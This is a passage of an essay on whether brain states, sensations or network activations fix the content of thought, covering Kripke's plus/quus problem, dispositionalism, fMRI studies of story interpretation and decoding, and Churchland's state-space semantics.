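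Ana could reply that she learned a method, not a list of sums. To add two numbers, she can count out two heaps of marbles, push them together and count the result. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein*, the sceptic answers that by "count" she may always have meant "quount". Quounting is the same as counting, except that it gives 5 for a heap made from two others if either had 57 or more marbles. Explicitly thinking "I mean the ordinary sum" doesn't help, since this rules out quus only if "ordinary sum" already has its usual meaning.

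The problem also arises outside arithmetic. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, repeats Kripke's example of a "tabair", which is either a table anywhere but at the base of the Eiffel Tower or a chair there. If someone has never visited the tower, their past is consistent with their having meant either table or tabair by "table".

### A headache and a cube

Perhaps Ana means plus because she has a unique kind of experience, which she knows by introspection. Kripke asks readers to imagine someone who gets a distinctive headache whenever they think of the plus sign. Ana could not work out from such a headache whether to answer 125 or 5. She could have it and give either answer, and the same seems true of a feeling of confidence or sudden understanding.

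Kripke wants to know what meaning plus consists in, and why it makes 125 the right answer, so a feeling that fixes what Ana means is not enough. Suppose the laws of nature gave this headache to everyone who means plus and to nobody else. The headache would then fix the meaning, but like the imaginary tingles, it would be only a symptom of meaning plus.

A picture looks more promising than a headache because it resembles what it shows, but it can still be applied in more than one way. Wittgenstein considered a person who pictures a cube on hearing the word "cube". The picture seems to settle that the word applies to cubes and not to, say, triangular prisms, but the same drawing fits a prism under a different method of matching drawings to objects. *The view that introspectible mental states determine meaning*, a short summary of a discussion by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, adds that a person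 who used this method could end up using "cube" for all prisms. Adding lines to show how the picture matches objects would not help, because a person could apply those in more than one way too.

Adding more mental images doesn't fix the rule either. Wright observes that a person learns no more about what they meant by "green" from remembering imagined green things than from remembering real ones. Each memory adds one example to a finite set, and any finite set of examples fits more than one rule.

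The plus and quus case gives a new reason to doubt that a person's sensory history fixes what they are thinking. Suppose Ben has had exactly the same sensations as Ana since birth, including those that came with every sum, but his brain has always been slightly different. If someone had asked him for 68 + 57, he would have said 5 and thought he was doing the same thing as before. If Ana means plus and Ben means quus, their thoughts differ although their sensory histories match. Burge's arthritis example supports the same conclusion, but it has to place the patient in a different community. A critic could say that nobody with Ana's sensory history would end up like Ben. That may be true of humans, but the reason would be how human brains learn, not the sensations.

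### What a person would say

Ana and Ben differed in one respect before anyone asked them about 68 + 57, since she would have said 125 and he would have said 5. Dispositionalists hold that meaning consists in such differences. On the simplest version of their view, to mean plus is to be disposed to give the sum.

Kripke's first objection is that dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that Ana would die before she finished reading them. The sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for those numbers, and then everything Ana is disposed to say fits both rules.

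In 1989, Boghossian found this unconvincing. Dispositions appear only under suitable conditions, and people can know what would happen under ideal conditions without knowing everything else that would be true. Physicists know how the volume of an ideal gas would change with pressure, although no real gas is ideal. Perhaps Ana would likewise give the sum of any two numbers if she had enough time and memory. Boghossian admitted that some idealisations are unfair, since no one would say a tortoise can overtake a hare just because it could if it were much bigger and faster. But he thought it was up to Kripke to show that this one was unfair.

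Boghossian himself argued against it in 2015, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), on the grounds that Ana differs from a fragile glass. We can imagine the glass breaking near a distant star without changing the glass, but Ana might need a brain the size of the universe to add the longest numbers. She could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess with such a brain, but that doesn't give her the potential to become world champion. This argument seems right, although dispositions can still distinguish plus from Kripke's original quus, which differs from plus at 57.

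The second objection is that people are disposed to make mistakes. Suppose a man always forgets to carry and answers 28 to 19 + 19. If his dispositions determine what he means, then he means some rule other than addition, and 28 is correct. Boghossian describes people who mistake certain cows for horses on dark nights. On the simple theory, their word "horse" would be true of those cows. Appealing to what the whole community would say does not solve the problem, because thousands of other people could make the same mistake.

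A dispositionalist could say that only what people would say in good conditions fixes what they mean. Boghossian argues that no one can specify those conditions without relying on the notion of meaning, because what people judge depends on what else they believe. A man who sees a currawong, an Australian bird, may take it for a magpie because he thinks magpies look like that, because he thinks only magpies live nearby, or because he trusts the Pope and believes the Pope called it one. Good conditions would have to exclude every belief that could mislead him, and the number of such beliefs is unlimited. To say which beliefs to exclude, the dispositionalist would have to say what they are about, which is what the theory was meant to explain.

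Kripke also objects that dispositions concern what Ana *will* answer, while meaning concerns what she *should* answer. Boghossian finds this objection less convincing, because he thinks that identifying the correct dispositions without mentioning meaning, perhaps as those of a properly working mind, might be enough to account for what she should answer.

Verheggen describes two newer replies that try to avoid these problems. Henry Jackman thinks Kripke went wrong by tying each word's meaning to particular dispositions. Jackman proposes interpreting everything a person is disposed to say together, which allows some of it to be mistaken. James Shaw argues that Ana meant addition because addition is the most regular way to continue from the good answers she and others have given. Shaw's proposal deals well with very long numbers, for which people have no dispositions to answer, but it needs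 a standard of regularity that does not depend on what people mean.

### Meaning that consists in nothing else

Boghossian concluded that the content of a thought might not consist in anything else, such as dispositions or feelings. Kripke had called an answer of this kind "desperate". He found it mysterious how a state of a finite mind could determine the right answer to infinitely many sums, and how people could know they were in such a state. Boghossian replied that Kripke had given no independent reason to think such states impossible.

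This view is compatible with the claim that the brain fixes thought. If everyone with a brain exactly like Ana's must mean plus, then her brain fixes what she means, even if no one can explain why that brain state goes with that meaning. So Boghossian's arguments against dispositionalism do not refute the claim that every difference in thought goes with a difference in the brain. The sceptic's conclusion would make that claim trivially true, because if nobody ever means anything, no two people's thoughts differ in content.

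### The argument from determinate content

Some philosophers use Kripke's problem to argue for phenomenal intentionality, the aboutness a mental state has because of how it feels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes arguments of this kind to George Graham, Terence Horgan, John Tienson and David Pitt, among others. They run roughly as follows:

1. People sometimes think about exactly one thing, such as plus and not quus.
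2. Behaviour, brain activity and causal links to the surroundings all leave open which thing it is.
3. Conscious experience can settle it, because thinking of one thing feels different from thinking of the other.
4. So thoughts get their determinate content from conscious experience.

Another common example for the second step is the difference between a rabbit and undetached rabbit parts, meaning a rabbit's ears, legs and so on while they are still attached. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts, so pointing can't distinguish the two. According to the argument, a Martian who knew every physical fact about Earth could not tell which of them people were thinking about.

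The third step requires cognitive phenomenology, a feeling of thinking that is not made up of sensory feelings. Sensory feelings are not enough, because a mental picture of a rabbit is equally a picture of its parts.

The main objection is that the argument leads to dualism, the view that consciousness is something over and above the physical. If physical facts fix how everything feels, and how everything feels fixes what people think, then physical facts fix what people think. But according to the second step, physical facts leave open what people think. Anyone who accepts that step and also holds that feelings fix thoughts must therefore deny that physical facts fix feelings. The encyclopedia mentions that Adam Pautz, who himself defends phenomenal intentionality, objects to the argument for related reasons.

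This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks the mind is physical, but it does not refute the argument, since some philosophers are dualists. A dualist can also keep the premise that every difference in thought goes with a difference in the brain, as long as laws of nature link feelings to brain states.

A physicalist could instead weaken the second step and say only that behaviour and causal links leave content open. Brain activity would then determine what a person thinks by determining how the thinking feels. This avoids dualism but makes the argument much less persuasive. If some brain activity can determine content, a critic can ask why it must do so through a feeling.

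One could also reject the first step. Perhaps nothing settles whether Ana means plus or a rule that differs from it only for numbers nobody could add. That would be surprising, but it would not affect any sum she could do.

### Whether a feel of thinking escapes the headache argument

In 1989, Boghossian considered it indisputable that feelings cannot give a symbol meaning. Pitt disagrees because he thinks the feel of a thought is unlike a headache. A headache isn't about addition, so a person who has one must still ask what it has to do with the plus sign. A picture of a cube is about something, but a person can still apply it in different ways. If Pitt is right that the feel of thinking of plus constitutes the thought's content, someone who has that feel is already thinking of plus and doesn't need to interpret the feel.

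Kripke's headache argument does not refute Pitt's view. Mistakes are also less of a problem for it than for dispositionalism, because the man who forgets to carry could have the feel of meaning plus while getting his sums wrong. But the view comes close to the answer that Kripke called desperate. On his view, a feeling that Ana has for a second or two somehow makes 125 the right answer to 68 + 57 and also fixes the right answer to every other sum. Pitt could borrow Boghossian's reply that Kripke has not shown this to be impossible, but he would still have to explain how a feeling does it.

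Introspection offers less support than it may seem to. Readers who think of plus and then quus may well notice a difference, but they probably think of quus through its definition, so the difference is a sensory one, with the number 57 and the word "otherwise" running through their heads. Ben never learned the definition, and for him quus is simply what "+" means. We would need to compare how adding feels to Ana with how it feels to Ben, and neither of them can do that. The rabbit example has the same weakness, since people usually think of undetached rabbit parts by silently saying those words.

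It is also unclear what a person would mean if her feeling did not match how she used the plus sign. Suppose Ana has the feeling that supposedly belongs to plus, but answers 5 to 68 + 57, checks her work and insists that she is going on as before. If the feeling fixes the content, she means plus and will make the same kind of mistake with every larger number without noticing. It seems more natural to say that she means quus. Pitt could reply that no one with that feeling would use the sign as Ana does, but he would then need to explain why the feeling rules out that use.

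## One story under two interpretations: how finely brain activity tracks thought

When Ana and Ben silently say the same ambiguous sentence and mean different things by it, their brains presumably differ. In *Same Story, Different Story*, Yeshurun, Swanson and Simony (2017) tested a similar case with a whole story. They played one recording to two groups of people after telling each group something different about the characters.

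The recording was an eleven-and-a-half-minute adaptation of a short story by J. D. Salinger. Arthur has come home from a party without his wife, Joanie, and phones his friend Lee, worried about where she is. A woman is lying beside Lee, and listeners can't tell from the story who she is. One group was told beforehand that she was Joanie, who had been having an affair with Lee for over a year. The other group was told that Arthur was paranoid and that the woman was Lee's girlfriend, Rose.

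The researchers analysed scans of 40 people, 20 in each group, after excluding four who moved too much and two who failed a comprehension test. Both groups got about 94% of the factual questions right, such as what the woman was doing when the phone rang, but they disagreed about the characters' motives. When asked why Lee didn't want Arthur to come over, people in the affair group tended to say that Arthur would find his wife there, while those in the paranoia group tended to say that Lee was desperate to sleep.

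### Where the groups differed

Functional MRI measures changes in blood oxygen that follow the activity of nerve cells by a few seconds. A scan divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, which in this study measured about 3 × 3 × 4 millimetres. For each voxel, Yeshurun and colleagues averaged each group's responses at 450 moments in the story, then calculated the distance between the two averages:

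D = √Σ(c(t) − p(t))²

Here c(t) is the affair group's average response at moment t, and p(t) is the paranoia group's. If the two differed by 0.1 at every moment, D would be √(450 × 0.01), or about 2.1. No two groups of people are exactly alike, so some distance will appear by chance. The researchers therefore shuffled people between the groups 100,000 times and looked for voxels where the real distance was larger than chance could plausibly explain.

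They found 2,009. Many were in areas that people use to think about what others believe and feel, such as the precuneus and the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes. Others were in the hippocampus, which is important for memory, and in prefrontal areas involved in understanding language. The auditory cortex showed no systematic difference.

Two groups can differ on average even if nobody could tell which group a particular person belonged to, so the researchers tested whether they could classify individuals. They set aside one person from each group, averaged the rest of each group, and checked which average each of the two people was closer to. This method beat chance in 1,446 of the 2,009 voxels, with accuracies from 66% to 88%, where guessing would give 50%. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers had chosen the voxels for how well they separated the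 same 40 people.

Yeshurun and colleagues also asked five raters how differently the groups would interpret each of 179 short segments of the story. In 785 voxels, the groups' responses differed more during segments where the raters expected the groups to attribute different beliefs to the characters. The same was true of emotions in 968 voxels. The correlations averaged a little over 0.2, so the ratings accounted for only about 5% of the variation in a typical one of these voxels. No voxel showed such a link for the characters' intentions, although the raters agreed most closely about those.

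The scans thus distinguished the two interpretations of the whole story fairly well, but matched their moment-to-moment details only loosely.

How well brain activity distinguishes the groups also depends on how finely one measures it. Chen, Zada and colleagues (2026), in *Context modulates brain state dynamics and behavioral responses during narrative comprehension*, reanalysed 38 of the scans. They averaged activity within 17 large networks and looked for recurring patterns. In a model with only two patterns, the affair group spent 62% of the story in one and 38% in the other, compared with 54% and 46% for the paranoia group. Guessing a listener's group from their pattern at a single moment would therefore be right about 54% of the time. The comparison with single voxels isn't entirely fair, since Yeshurun and colleagues used each person's response to the whole story. But it shows how two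 people can be in the same brain state on a coarse definition and in different states on a finer one.

### Whether the listeners had the same sensations

Everyone heard the same recording, but sensory states also include images, inner speech and emotions. A listener who thinks the woman is Joanie may picture a guilty face and feel sorry for Arthur, while one who thinks she is Rose may picture a tired face and find Arthur annoying. The experiment shows that people can hear the same sounds, interpret them differently and differ in brain activity. It doesn't show that people with the same sensations can have different thoughts, because it did not control for differences in images, inner speech and emotions.

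The auditory cortex result suggests that the words sounded much the same to both groups, although failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than showing there is none. No part of the visual cortex is among the regions that separated the groups, which counts somewhat against a consistent difference in imagery. But averaging across a group would largely remove images that varied from listener to listener. *Inferior parietal lobule and early visual areas support elicitation of individualized meanings* describes an experiment in which people listed words that segments of a story brought to mind. It links individual differences in meaning to early visual areas and the parietal lobe, so imagery may well vary with interpretation.

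Comparing people with themselves rules out the possibility that the two groups' brains differed to begin with. In *Narrative “twist” shifts within-individual neural representations of dissociable story features* (Sava-Segal, Gralla and Finn, 2026), 36 adults listened to an audio story twice in a row. At first, Steve seems to be a grumpy customer shopping for a dress, and Lucy a friendly, pushy shopkeeper. Halfway through, listeners learn that Steve is struggling to survive an apocalypse and that Lucy is a robot working against him. On the second hearing, the first half therefore means something new, while the second half means much the same as before.

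For each brain region, the researchers compared the patterns of activity at the same moment of the story in the first and second hearings. The patterns changed more in the first half of the story than in the second half. Averaged over the whole cortex, the difference was small, about 0.01 on a scale where 0 means identical patterns and 1 means unrelated ones. It was largest in regions such as the left hippocampus and the precuneus. The primary auditory cortex again showed no significant change.

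Sava-Segal and colleagues also compared five episodes that listeners said they had reinterpreted with five others from the same half of the story. In one reinterpreted episode, Lucy remarks that Steve is skinny, which listeners understand differently once they know he is living through an apocalypse. Activity along the left temporal lobe changed more for the reinterpreted episodes than for the others. Comparing episodes ties brain activity to particular thoughts more closely than comparing whole stories does.

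Early visual areas also showed weaker changes. The researchers attribute these at least partly to people looking at the on-screen slider they used to rate Lucy. But listeners might also have pictured a shop the first time and a ruined city the second. As with the Salinger story, a critic could say that the thoughts differed only because the images did. To rule this out, a study would need listeners who reported the same images, or none, under both interpretations.

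Film viewers show a similar effect. According to *Neural representations of naturalistic events are updated*, some brain areas responded more alike among viewers who thought a character was a doctor than between those viewers and others who already knew he was a ghost.

### The same meaning through eyes and ears

In the reverse case, the meaning stays the same and the sensations change. Deniz, Nunez-Elizalde and colleagues (2019), in *The Representation of Semantic Information Across Human Cerebral Cortex*, had nine people both listen to and read more than two hours of autobiographical stories from a radio programme. During reading, the words appeared one at a time, each for exactly as long as the speaker had taken to say it.

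The researchers described each word with 985 numbers, which record how often it appears near each of 985 common words in a huge collection of text. Words used in similar contexts, such as "cat" and "dog", get similar numbers. For each voxel, they estimated how much its response depended on each number, then used these estimates to predict its response to a story they hadn't used to make them. They also included features such as sound frequencies and letters in the model, so that they wouldn't mistake a response to sounds or shapes for a response to meaning.

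They then used estimates from listening to predict responses to reading, and vice versa. The predictions succeeded across much of the temporal, parietal and prefrontal cortex, but generally failed in the sensory areas. In *The cortical representation of language timescales is shared between reading and listening*, Chen, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) found that reading and listening also share brain areas for following language over shorter and longer stretches.

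The predictions were far from exact. When Deniz and colleagues averaged the results over all nine people, the correlation between predicted and actual responses in the best voxel was 0.27 for listening and 0.28 for reading. A correlation of 0.28 accounts for about 8% of the variation in responses. Results for individual people were better, because averaging brains of different shapes blurs the detail.

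The 985 numbers also capture a sentence's topic much better than its claim. "The cat is behind the suitcase" and "the suitcase is behind the cat" contain the same words, so over the two seconds it takes to say either one, the model would assign them nearly the same numbers, even though Ana could be thinking either of two different things. The result is good evidence that the same brain areas respond to what a story is about, however the story is presented, but weaker evidence that they distinguish one complete thought from another.

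Reading and listening may also be more alike than they seem. Many people hear the words in their heads as they read, and this inner sound is a sensory state that could also occur in listening. But the sights and sounds themselves differ, so the same thought can probably still come with different sensations, as in Ana's daylight and lamplight pictures.

### Colour knowledge in people born blind

People who have been blind since birth have never seen a colour, but they know that roses are red because they have heard it from others or worked it out. *Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain* (2020) compares colour knowledge in blind and sighted people. Some brain regions supported this knowledge only in sighted people, but one region near the front of the left temporal lobe supported it in both groups.

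Blind people might instead base their knowledge of colours on other sensations. John Locke described a blind man who said that scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* discusses this possibility and describes an experiment in which people judged the similarity of colours named by different words. These similarities were reflected in the visual cortex activity of sighted people, but in the activity of language-related areas of the upper temporal lobe in blind people. This makes it less likely that blind people rely on other sensations, but the auditory cortex is close to these areas, so scanning them is not ideal for ruling out imagined sounds.

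If a blind person and a sighted person can both think that roses are red, then the thought doesn't require a particular sensory history. Some philosophers hold that one way of thinking about red requires experiencing it. They can accept this conclusion, because they allow other ways of thinking about red. The stronger claim that all thinking involves sensory processes is harder to reconcile with the findings, unless those processes can differ greatly between people.

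Even in sighted people, activity in the visual cortex may not be enough for knowing what colour something is. In *Object knowledge representation in the human visual cortex*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed grey pictures of fruit and vegetables to 33 people whose strokes had largely spared the visual areas involved, and asked whether each item was normally red. They measured how closely activity in these areas reflected the items' usual colours, and the condition of the nerve fibres connecting these areas to the language region at the front of the left temporal lobe.

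People with more damage to the fibres did worse on tests of colour knowledge and had weaker traces of that knowledge in the visual cortex. The correlation between the damage and the traces was 0.54 in one version of the analysis, which took the total size of the damage into account. All the patients could match the word "red" to a red patch, so they understood the word. Other damage from the strokes might explain some of the link, but the study suggests that what the visual cortex contributes to a thought depends on its connections to other areas.

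### Reading a thought from a scan

Telling from a scan which group a listener belonged to is a simple form of decoding. Other decoders produce sentences. Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings*, scanned three people while each listened to 16 hours of stories. A language model then generated wordings for a new story, and a program kept those whose predicted brain activity best matched the scan. The results often gave the gist in different words, and at 72% to 82% of the moments tested they were closer to the original than expected by chance. The decoder also recovered some of the meaning when people silently told themselves a story or watched films without sound. But it needed hours of training on the same person, and it failed if that person didn't cooperate.

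Horikawa (2025), in *Mind captioning*, decoded descriptions of short videos from the brain activity of six people who had watched them. About half the time, a description picked out the right video from 100 candidates. The method also worked, less accurately, when people recalled a video from memory. It didn't depend on the brain's language areas, so it seems to do more than pick up inner speech, although it may well pick up mental images.

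If a decoder can identify a thought from brain activity, the activity carries information about the thought but doesn't necessarily fix it. If a decoder identified the listener's interpretation with 88% accuracy, and mistakes were equally common in both directions, about 0.53 bits of the original one bit of uncertainty would remain. At 66% accuracy, about 0.92 bits would remain.

Even a decoder that made no mistakes in the experiment would not settle whether brain activity fixes the content of a thought. Suppose it told the affair group from the paranoia group by detecting irritation with Arthur. It would misclassify a listener who believed in the affair but still found Arthur irritating, and the experiment might not have included anyone like that. The activity would be a clue to the thought, as a picture of the Eiffel Tower is a clue that someone is thinking about Paris. A decoder also chooses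 only among the options it was built to distinguish. Two listeners in the affair group might disagree about whether Joanie loves Lee, but a program that sorts people into two groups would put them both in the same one.

*Introduction to the topical collection ‘locating representations in the brain’* (Robins and De Brigard, 2024) explains why a correlation doesn't settle what a brain state represents. A correlation can't separate things that always occur together, such as a rabbit and its undetached parts, and it explains mistakes no better than dispositions do. A tree's rings also correlate with its age, but few people would say that the tree represents its age.

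One response looks at how the rest of the brain uses the activity. For example, some cells in a cat's visual cortex respond to lines at a particular angle, and the cat's motor system uses their signals to adjust its movements. This helps explain why the cells represent angles and how they can misrepresent them. Robins and De Brigard doubt that such explanations extend easily from lines and colours to complicated thoughts. Still, they suggest a better test than decoding alone, which is to change the activity and see whether the person then thinks something else.

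Brain activity could fix the content of a thought even if a decoder fails to recover it. A voxel of 36 cubic millimetres contains a huge number of nerve cells, and many different patterns of firing could use the same amount of oxygen. Tang's decoder might therefore miss a distinction that is clear in the firing of individual cells.

### Prinz on where consciousness arises

In the National Humanities Center essay, Jesse Prinz, who holds that all feelings are sensory, divides vision into three levels. The lowest registers small edges and bits of colour. The intermediate level combines them into whole shapes, seen from a particular angle. The highest level responds the same way to a rose seen from any angle, which helps people recognise it. Prinz thinks that only activity at the intermediate level is ever conscious, and only when the person is paying attention.

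Prinz argues that the intermediate level matches experience best. When two colours alternate very quickly, people see a single blended colour, but the lowest level still responds to each one separately. High-level cells often respond the same way whether an object faces left or right, though people can see which way it faces. He thinks hearing works similarly, with the intermediate level preserving details such as accent and pitch.

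If he is right, most of the areas that separated the listeners to Salinger's story are too far from the senses to be conscious. The listeners' interpretations would affect how the story felt only through images, inner words and emotions. The experiments are compatible with this, but they don't support it over the view that thinking has a feel of its own, because the researchers did not ask what listening to the story felt like. A real test would check whether people can report different experiences of the same story while their intermediate-level activity matches for every sense. If they can, Prinz's view has a serious problem. Matching activity in the auditory cortex isn't enough, because he could attribute the different experiences to sight or emotion.

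### Whether a correlate must match in content

Some neuroscientists hold that the neural correlate of a visual experience must be sufficient for the experience and must also represent exactly what the experience represents. Noë and Thompson (2004), in *Are There Neural Correlates of Consciousness?*, call the second requirement the matching-content doctrine. For example, if someone sees a bright patch beside a dark one, the correlate must represent exactly that.

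The doctrine is appealing because it seems to explain why a particular brain activity accompanies a particular experience, and it doesn't require a literal picture in the brain. For example, when someone sees a brighter patch to the left of a darker one, the cells for the brighter patch don't have to be to the left of the cells for the darker one.

Noë and Thompson argue that no experiment has found such a match. They concentrate on what seems to be the most promising evidence, from experiments that show each eye a different image, so that the person's experience switches between the two every few seconds. In one study, a monkey saw bars moving up with one eye and down with the other, and signalled which way they seemed to be moving. Of the cells recorded in an area that responds to movement, 22% changed their activity along with the monkey's reports. But half of those responded when the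 monkey reported the opposite of their preferred direction. Even a cell whose activity always followed the monkey's reports would represent something much simpler than the monkey's experience, which presumably included bars of a certain width in a certain place.

This criticism is convincing, and it applies at least as strongly to thoughts. A voxel in the precuneus that responds differently in the two groups doesn't thereby represent that Lee is lying to Arthur. But the argument that a thought and its sensory state have different correlates needs only the weaker idea of activity sufficient for a thought. Noë and Thompson think their arguments cast doubt on this idea too, though they accept that consciousness depends causally on the brain.

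### Davidson and Wittgenstein

Donald Davidson's claim that thoughts cannot differ without a physical difference was part of a theory in which each individual thought is a physical event, but no strict laws connect kinds of thought with kinds of brain event. He reasoned that thoughts have physical effects, as when Ana's thought about the cat makes her move the suitcase, and that causes and effects always fall under strict laws. If no such law mentions thoughts as such, the law that covers Ana's thought must describe it in physical terms, so the thought must be a physical event.

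Brain scans provide little evidence for or against this theory. Davidson allowed for rough generalisations about thoughts and brains, and an accuracy of 88% is far from a strict law. Even perfect accuracy in one person would not establish a law that held for everyone. Nor could a correlation show that a thought *is* a brain event rather than an effect of one. The theory matters more for how to interpret the scans. If Davidson is right, people who think that Lee is lying may not all share a single kind of brain activity, and researchers should expect the similarities they find between people to be approximate.

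Ludwig Wittgenstein made a more radical suggestion in remark 608 of the posthumous collection *Zettel*. He thought it natural to suppose that no brain process is correlated with thinking, so that nobody could read a person's thoughts from their brain. He allowed that orderly nerve signals might go with speech or writing, but asked why that order must continue further into the brain. He compared this to a plant whose seeds always grow into the same kind of plant, although nothing in a seed corresponds to the plant it will become. Someone could predict what would grow only by knowing which plant the seed came from.

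If two seeds could be exactly alike and still grow into different plants, two brains could presumably be exactly alike while the people thought different things. It would then be false that every difference in thought goes with a difference in the brain. Externalists also reject this premise, but they do so because of what the thoughts are about. Brain scans can't rule this possibility out, because no scan shows everything in a brain.

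The experiments count against the claim that nobody could read thoughts from brain activity. Someone sympathetic to Wittgenstein could reply that the decoders detect inner speech, images and emotions, and not the thinking itself. This is plausible for silently told stories, where Wittgenstein expected some order anyway. It is less plausible for Sava-Segal's listeners, whose activity changed most in the episodes they said they had come to understand differently. Emotions or images could still be responsible, but they would have to follow the listeners' understanding quite closely, so detecting them in the brain would still reveal something about people's thoughts.

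## Two networks trained on one task: whether activations or their similarities fix content

An activation (the list of numbers a layer produces for one input) is more like a brain state than a sensation. Two sensations are the same if they feel the same, but two activations are the same only if every number matches. So the fact that sensations are too coarse to fix thoughts is no reason to think activations are too coarse to fix what a network represents.

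Other arguments about thoughts do apply to networks. Putnam and Burge argued that thinkers with matching brains can differ in what they mean or think. If they are right, networks with matching activations might also differ in content. Wittgenstein asked why a picture of a cube applies only to cubes, and one can also ask why a list of activations represents one thing rather than another.

Networks also raise their own problem, because an activation leaves out the network's weights, which are the nearest thing it has to the connections between nerve cells. A full description of Ana's brain would include those connections as well as the cells' current firing.

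### Swapping two units

Suppose network A detects cats and has two units in its hidden (middle) layer. A picture of a cat produces the activation (3, 1) in that layer, and the weights from the layer to the output are (1, −1). The output is 3 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 2, and any positive output means "cat".

Network B is network A with its two hidden units swapped, along with all their connections. The same picture produces the activation (1, 3) in B, the output weights are (−1, 1), and the output is again 2. A and B produce the same output for every picture. But putting A's activation (3, 1) into B gives an output of 3 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = −2, which means "no cat".

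So an activation has a role only in combination with the weights applied to it. If what an activation represents depends even partly on how the network uses it, then (3, 1) can represent different things in A and B. Within A, the activation fixes the output as long as the weights stay the same, so this problem doesn't arise.

Anyone who compares networks faces this problem in practice. The units in a layer of ten can be arranged in 3,628,800 different orders without changing what the network does. Two networks that start training from different random weights are very unlikely to end up with their units in the same order.

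### Content as a position among other states

The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that the content of a network's activations depends on how they are arranged. An activation is a list of numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. According to Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, Churchland at first thought a point got its content from its position along each dimension. By 1998, he thought its content depended on its position relative to other points that have content and on its causal relations to stable features of the environment.

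The newer version deals well with the swapped units. Suppose that a dog produces (3, 4) in network A and a suitcase produces (0, 6). In network B, they produce (4, 3) and (6, 0). The distances between the points are the same in both networks:

| | Cat | Dog | Suitcase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Cat** | 0 | 3 | 5.8 |
| **Dog** | 3 | 0 | 3.6 |
| **Suitcase** | 5.8 | 3.6 | 0 |

Other harmless changes do affect the distances. In many networks, doubling the weights that lead into a unit doubles its activation, and halving the weight that leads out of it cancels the effect on the output. Doing this to A's second unit changes the three activations to (3, 2), (3, 8) and (0, 12). The outputs are still 2, −1 and −6, but the dog is now closer to the suitcase, at a distance of 5, than to the cat, at 6.

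If distances alone fixed content, this change would alter what the network represents without altering any of its answers. A defender of Churchland could avoid this result by dividing each unit's activation by its usual size before measuring distances. But this shows that a network's similarity structure depends on how similarity is measured, and the defender would have to explain why one measure is the right one.

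### Fodor and Lepore's objections

Fodor and Lepore, Churchland's main critics, had been arguing with him since 1992. In *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999), they ask what makes a dimension in one person's space the same as a dimension in another's. Suppose two people have the same concept of Nebraska, except that one also thinks it is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and the other has never heard of Guadalajara. The first person's space then has a dimension that the second's lacks, and Churchland's theory doesn't determine how similar the two concepts are. Agreement on the shared dimensions may not be enough to make concepts similar. Two people could agree on how hard, dark and heavy rocks are, while one of them also believes rocks are livelier than turtles.

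Fodor and Lepore also ask what gives the dimensions their meaning. In Churchland's example of a space of faces, one dimension might be the width of the nose. If the representation of a face gets its content from its position on that dimension, the dimension can't get its content from the faces. Placing the dimension in a further space would raise the same question about that space's dimensions. Churchland's answer is that causal links to the world give the dimensions their meaning. Fodor and Lepore reply that if a link to red things is enough to make a dimension about redness, a link to dogs should be enough to make a state about dogs, whatever the state's position in the space.

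They doubt that similarity of content is useful in any case. If Nixon is in a coma on his deathbed, his state is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is still false. Shea answers that someone who believes in similar contents can accept that exactly the same content is possible and deny only that it occurs in practice. This is a fair reply to the charge that similarity makes no sense without sameness, but we still need to know exactly what would make a given thought true.

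### Networks that learned to sort colours

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, tried to show that one can compare two networks without matching their dimensions. They trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. To imitate species with different senses, they described the samples in four ways. Three descriptions gave the amount of light at 12 wavelengths, as 12 numbers, as 96 ones and zeros, or with five units for each number. The fourth gave only the sample's place in the list, from 1 to 627, which carried some information about colour because the list was in order of colour.

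They trained five networks on each description, starting from different random weights. For each network, they measured the distance between the hidden activations for every pair of samples (196,251 distances), then correlated these distances with those from other networks. Overall scale doesn't affect the correlation, and rotating or reflecting the whole space doesn't change the distances. Swapping two units is a reflection, so A and B would have a correlation of 1.

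Pairs of networks with the same description always scored above 0.87. Pairs with different descriptions of the light scored above 0.8, and comparisons with the list numbers scored somewhat lower. However, some of this agreement existed before any training, when two of the light descriptions already had a correlation of nearly 1 with each other and the third had a correlation of about 0.6 with both.

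A second experiment varied the number of hidden units from one to ten. Networks with one or two failed to learn the task. The others had an average correlation of 0.93 with networks of different sizes that used the same description. The correlation between hidden and input distances was only 0.23 for the light readings and 0.33 for the list numbers, so the networks hadn't simply copied their inputs. But networks that used the light readings had a correlation of only about 0.3 with those that used the list numbers. Laakso and Cottrell think the most likely reason is that they trained these networks for less time.

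The experiments are good evidence that a network's size has little effect on its similarity structure, but weaker evidence that its "senses" have little effect. All the networks also learned the same five labels, which would make them more likely to group the samples in the same way.

Churchland called this work a decisive answer to the question about dimensions. Fodor and Lepore reply that it concerns the wrong dimensions, because each dimension in the experiment is a unit, and they had asked about dimensions with meanings, such as hardness. They also see no reason why similar patterns of activity must have similar contents when the networks differ in size. A pattern that makes an animal flee might do something else, or nothing, if the same neurons were part of a bigger brain, depending on the new connections. The swapped units also illustrate how a pattern's effect depends on connections.

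Shea thinks they have misunderstood how such networks represent things. On his view, content belongs to clusters of nearby points, not to single units, and networks with different numbers of units can form the same clusters. This seems a good answer for networks that sort things into categories. Shea adds that a high score shows two networks have the same contents only if they also give the same outputs for the same samples. A low score doesn't show that the contents differ, since two networks could have the same clusters in different arrangements.

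The experiments do not settle what fixes content. Laakso and Cottrell could pair up the points only because they knew which sample had produced each one. The distances show that two networks treat the same samples as alike, but not that the samples are red. Shea accepts that this has to come from outside the network. He uses the distances to decide which activations count as the same vehicle, and the network's relations to its environment to decide what the vehicle represents. Position in the space therefore still has an explanatory role, although it no longer fixes content.

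### Representational similarity analysis

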